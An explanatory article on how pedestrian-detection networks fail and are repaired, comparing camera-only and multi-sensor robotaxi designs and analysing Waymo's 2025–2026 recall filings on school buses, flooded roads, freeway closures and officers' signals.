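In the running example with four training points, adding a single correct label can cause new errors. The function $f(x) = 3 - x$ misses the person crouching at $x = 4.25$. Suppose the team adds that person to the training set with a target output of 1, and the new network joins neighbouring points by straight lines. Its output rises from −1 at $x = 4$ to 1 at 4.25, then falls to −2 at 5. The network now detects the crouching person, but its output is positive everywhere between 4.125 and 4.5, so it mistakes a post at 4.4, which $f$ classified correctly, for a pedestrian. Adding a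 labelled post at 4.4 would narrow the region of error, but the team would then have to look for the next error.

In a real detector, an improved average can hide such losses. If the old network misses 50 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 40, the new one may have fixed 35 of the old misses and added 25 others. Developers therefore rerun the same test scenes after every update and look at each person whom only the old network detected. Even then, a detector that passes all of 300 old scenes of one kind may miss up to 1 per cent of people in such scenes, by the rule of three.

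### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar an unnecessary expense for robotaxis and argues that Waymo's combination of sensors can create "sensor contention", which increases risk. Another argument for cameras is that people drive by sight, on roads designed for it. Cameras are also cheap enough to install in every car a company sells, so millions of customers can supply recordings of rare cases.

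Combining sensors can help because they fail under different conditions. A camera captures colour and the text on signs, but low sun can blind it. Lidar measures distance directly and works at night because it emits its own light. Radar provides less detail but works in fog that stops the other two. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the possible gain on nuScenes, a collection of street recordings. The camera-only version scored a mean average precision of about 36 per cent for locating objects in three dimensions, the lidar-only version 65 and the combined version 69. Camera-only methods have improved considerably since, and the test favours lidar because it rewards accurate distances.

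Musk's objection reflects a real design problem, because some rule has to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and reports one phantom pedestrian per 1,000 km, while a lidar channel misses one in 500 and reports two phantoms per 1,000 km. If the car brakes when either channel reports a person, and their errors are independent, it misses one person in 500,000 but brakes for three phantoms per 1,000 km. If it brakes only when both channels report a person, nearly all the phantoms disappear, but it misses three people in 1,000, three times as many as with the camera alone, so a badly chosen rule can make two sensors more dangerous than one. A network that takes both inputs can learn when to rely on each sensor, but only for conditions in its training data.

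The figure of one in 500,000 also no longer holds if the channels share a weakness. If one pedestrian in 10,000 stands in smoke so thick that neither sensor detects them, the car misses at least one in 10,000, which is 50 times the original figure. The table lists causes that can affect every channel at once.

| Cause | Cameras only | Cameras, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | can blind all cameras that face it | lidar and radar still measure the scene |
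| Thick smoke or dust | affects all cameras | affects cameras and lidar; radar sees further, with little detail |
| Life-size picture of a person | can mislead every camera | lidar measures a flat surface |
| Posture missing from the labelling guide | missing for every camera | missing for every network trained with that guide |
| Error in a shared fusion network | reaches the whole output | reaches the whole output |
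| Wrong rule for closed lanes | remains | remains |

Tesla's design is vulnerable to the problems in the first two rows, which the federal investigation of its visibility monitor also covers. Waymo's design removes more of the physical causes, but its three sensor types all feed a single encoder, so errors in what that encoder learned affect all three. Neither design helps if the software measures every traffic cone correctly and still fails to conclude that the lane is closed.

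Musk also said that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor contention, meaning disagreement between sensors. Waymo has since begun offering passengers freeway rides, but stopped them a year later. No published account attributes that decision to sensor contention, so the withdrawal does not support his argument.

### Independent checks and a narrower domain

An independent check compares the planned path with evidence that does not come from the main network's list of objects. Simple code could stop the car whenever lidar detects something solid ahead, whatever its class. This would protect a person lying on the road even if the labelling guide omitted such people. The factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash could have served as another such check. The drawback is that these checks also make the car brake for harmless things,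 such as a drifting plastic bag or steam from a drain. They also protect less if they rely on the same faulty object list as the planner.

Narrowing the operational design domain reduces a car's exposure to conditions its network may handle badly, but doesn't change the network. If dangerous floods occur only during heavy rain, and heavy rain falls in 3 per cent of operating hours, a robotaxi company can avoid the floods by suspending service for that 3 per cent. The restriction depends on the accuracy of the forecast or map used to apply it. If forecasts miss one flood in ten, cars are still exposed to that tenth, with the same software as before.

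### What Waymo's recall filings disclose

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 provide a public record of several repairs. Because Waymo owns its vehicles, it can update the whole fleet's software within days. The table below counts vehicles with the affected software, so the same vehicle can be counted in several rows.

| Behaviour | Recall | Vehicles | Events disclosed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
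| Driving on past stopped school buses | 25E084 | 3,067 | 12 citations | software, November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 26E026 | 3,791 | 1 | restricted operation; final remedy in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 26E035 | 3,871 | at least 13 | software, June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 26E086 | 4,488 | 11 | no freeway driving; final remedy pending |
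| Moving off against an officer's signal | 26E087 | 4,488 | 1 collision | software, November 2026 |

Such filings seldom show whether perception, planning or a hand-written rule failed. The official form has a field for the cause, but it is blank in the filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Any explanation has to come from the description of the defect, which a company can word as broadly as it likes.

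### School buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a side effect of the kind discussed above. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the update. The filing does not state whether the new prediction method came from retraining or from rewritten code.

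Waymo noticed the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating an increase in such events, and Waymo rolled out a correction to the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company counted 12 related citations and no collisions. It also stated that the sensors that detect vulnerable road users stayed fully functional as the cars passed the buses. That is relevant to the risk of hitting a child, but the cars still broke a rule that exists because children may step out unexpectedly.

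Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district had already complained that five incidents occurred after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the correction reached the whole fleet, a Waymo passed a bus in Austin that was picking up pupils. The findings on that case in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) are preliminary.

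In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Austin district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six more. In one of the Austin violations, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

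Both statements can be true. The correction may have removed the behaviour described in the filing but left another cause, which later updates may have fixed. NHTSA has asked what caused the later incidents and has not yet reported an answer. The absence of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period since March includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it.

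### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The filing does not establish whether the software misjudged the depth or lacked a rule to stop, and these two faults would need different repairs.

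The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was a sensible first response because it did not depend on knowing the cause, but it left the car's reaction to a flooded lane unchanged. In May the company was still developing the final remedy.

### Freeway closures, before and after the repair

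The construction-zone recall began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April 2026. Waymo's cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

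The filing gives two reasons for those seven, joined by "and/or": the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and it did not recognise the construction zone. This could mean a planning error, a perception error or both. The wording about Phoenix is clearer, but it still does not establish whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected them but did not interpret them as applicable.

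The 13 events happened on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the events are closer to three independent failures than to 13. The total is also a minimum, because the filing mentions "other events" without counting them.

When Waymo first filed on 17 June, NHTSA's form described the remedy only in general terms. The 2 July version lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, lower speed when the car may already be in one, and more help from remote staff. Waymo changed perception, planning and operations together, which is reasonable when the cause is uncertain but makes it harder to learn which change helped. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

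Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded another eight events in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November it narrowed the conditions under which the cars could operate, but three more cars entered a construction area marked with cones on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The first restriction evidently did not cover every closure the cars could meet. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

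California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. A spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department said these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo also stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country and filed the new recall on 19 November. At the end of that month, Waymo still had no final remedy.

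The new recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* paraphrases the company as attributing the events to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Tiền Phong is more definite, reporting that eight cars did not correctly recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. A newspaper's summary is weak evidence that perception alone was to blame, especially since the June filing left the same question open.

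The cars still entered some closed lanes after the June remedy. This does not establish that the remedy failed to help, because the accounts omit how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update. If the cars met ten times as many closures in autumn as in spring, 11 events could be an improvement.

None of the 11 events caused a collision or an injury, but that is poor evidence that the next entry will be harmless. If the events are independent, the chance that such an entry ends in a collision could be as high as 24 per cent (the exact upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

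### An officer hidden by traffic

The recall on manual traffic control follows a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and the car stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. Tiền Phong reports that when the view ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably continue to follow a command while the person who gave it was out of sight.

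By that account, the car recognised the signal correctly. More images of officers would not have solved the problem, because the signal is not visible in frames where traffic hides the officer. The missing requirement is that a command to stop remains valid until the officer or another authorised person changes it. Engineers can write this rule down and test it in simulation by hiding the officer for different lengths of time. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

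### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo generally responds to safety concerns by saying that its cars crash less than people do. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told The Robot Report in 2025 that Waymo has "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", or about 92 per cent fewer. Both comparisons are the company's own, and they depend on matching the human figures to the streets and conditions in which its cars drive.

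If the figures are accurate, they are a serious argument against halting the service, because some passengers would switch to cars with human drivers. But they cannot show that a particular gap is closed. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars cause five. A new weakness that adds one crash raises Waymo's count by a fifth, but Waymo's advantage over human drivers only falls from 95 to 94 per cent fewer crashes. Events without a collision, including all 11 entries into closed lanes, do not affect the comparison.

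The figures also don't measure how much worse a crash could have been. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car in Santa Monica. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the company said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are examining the case. If Waymo's account is right, quick detection made the crash much less severe, but it would still count as one collision with a pedestrian.
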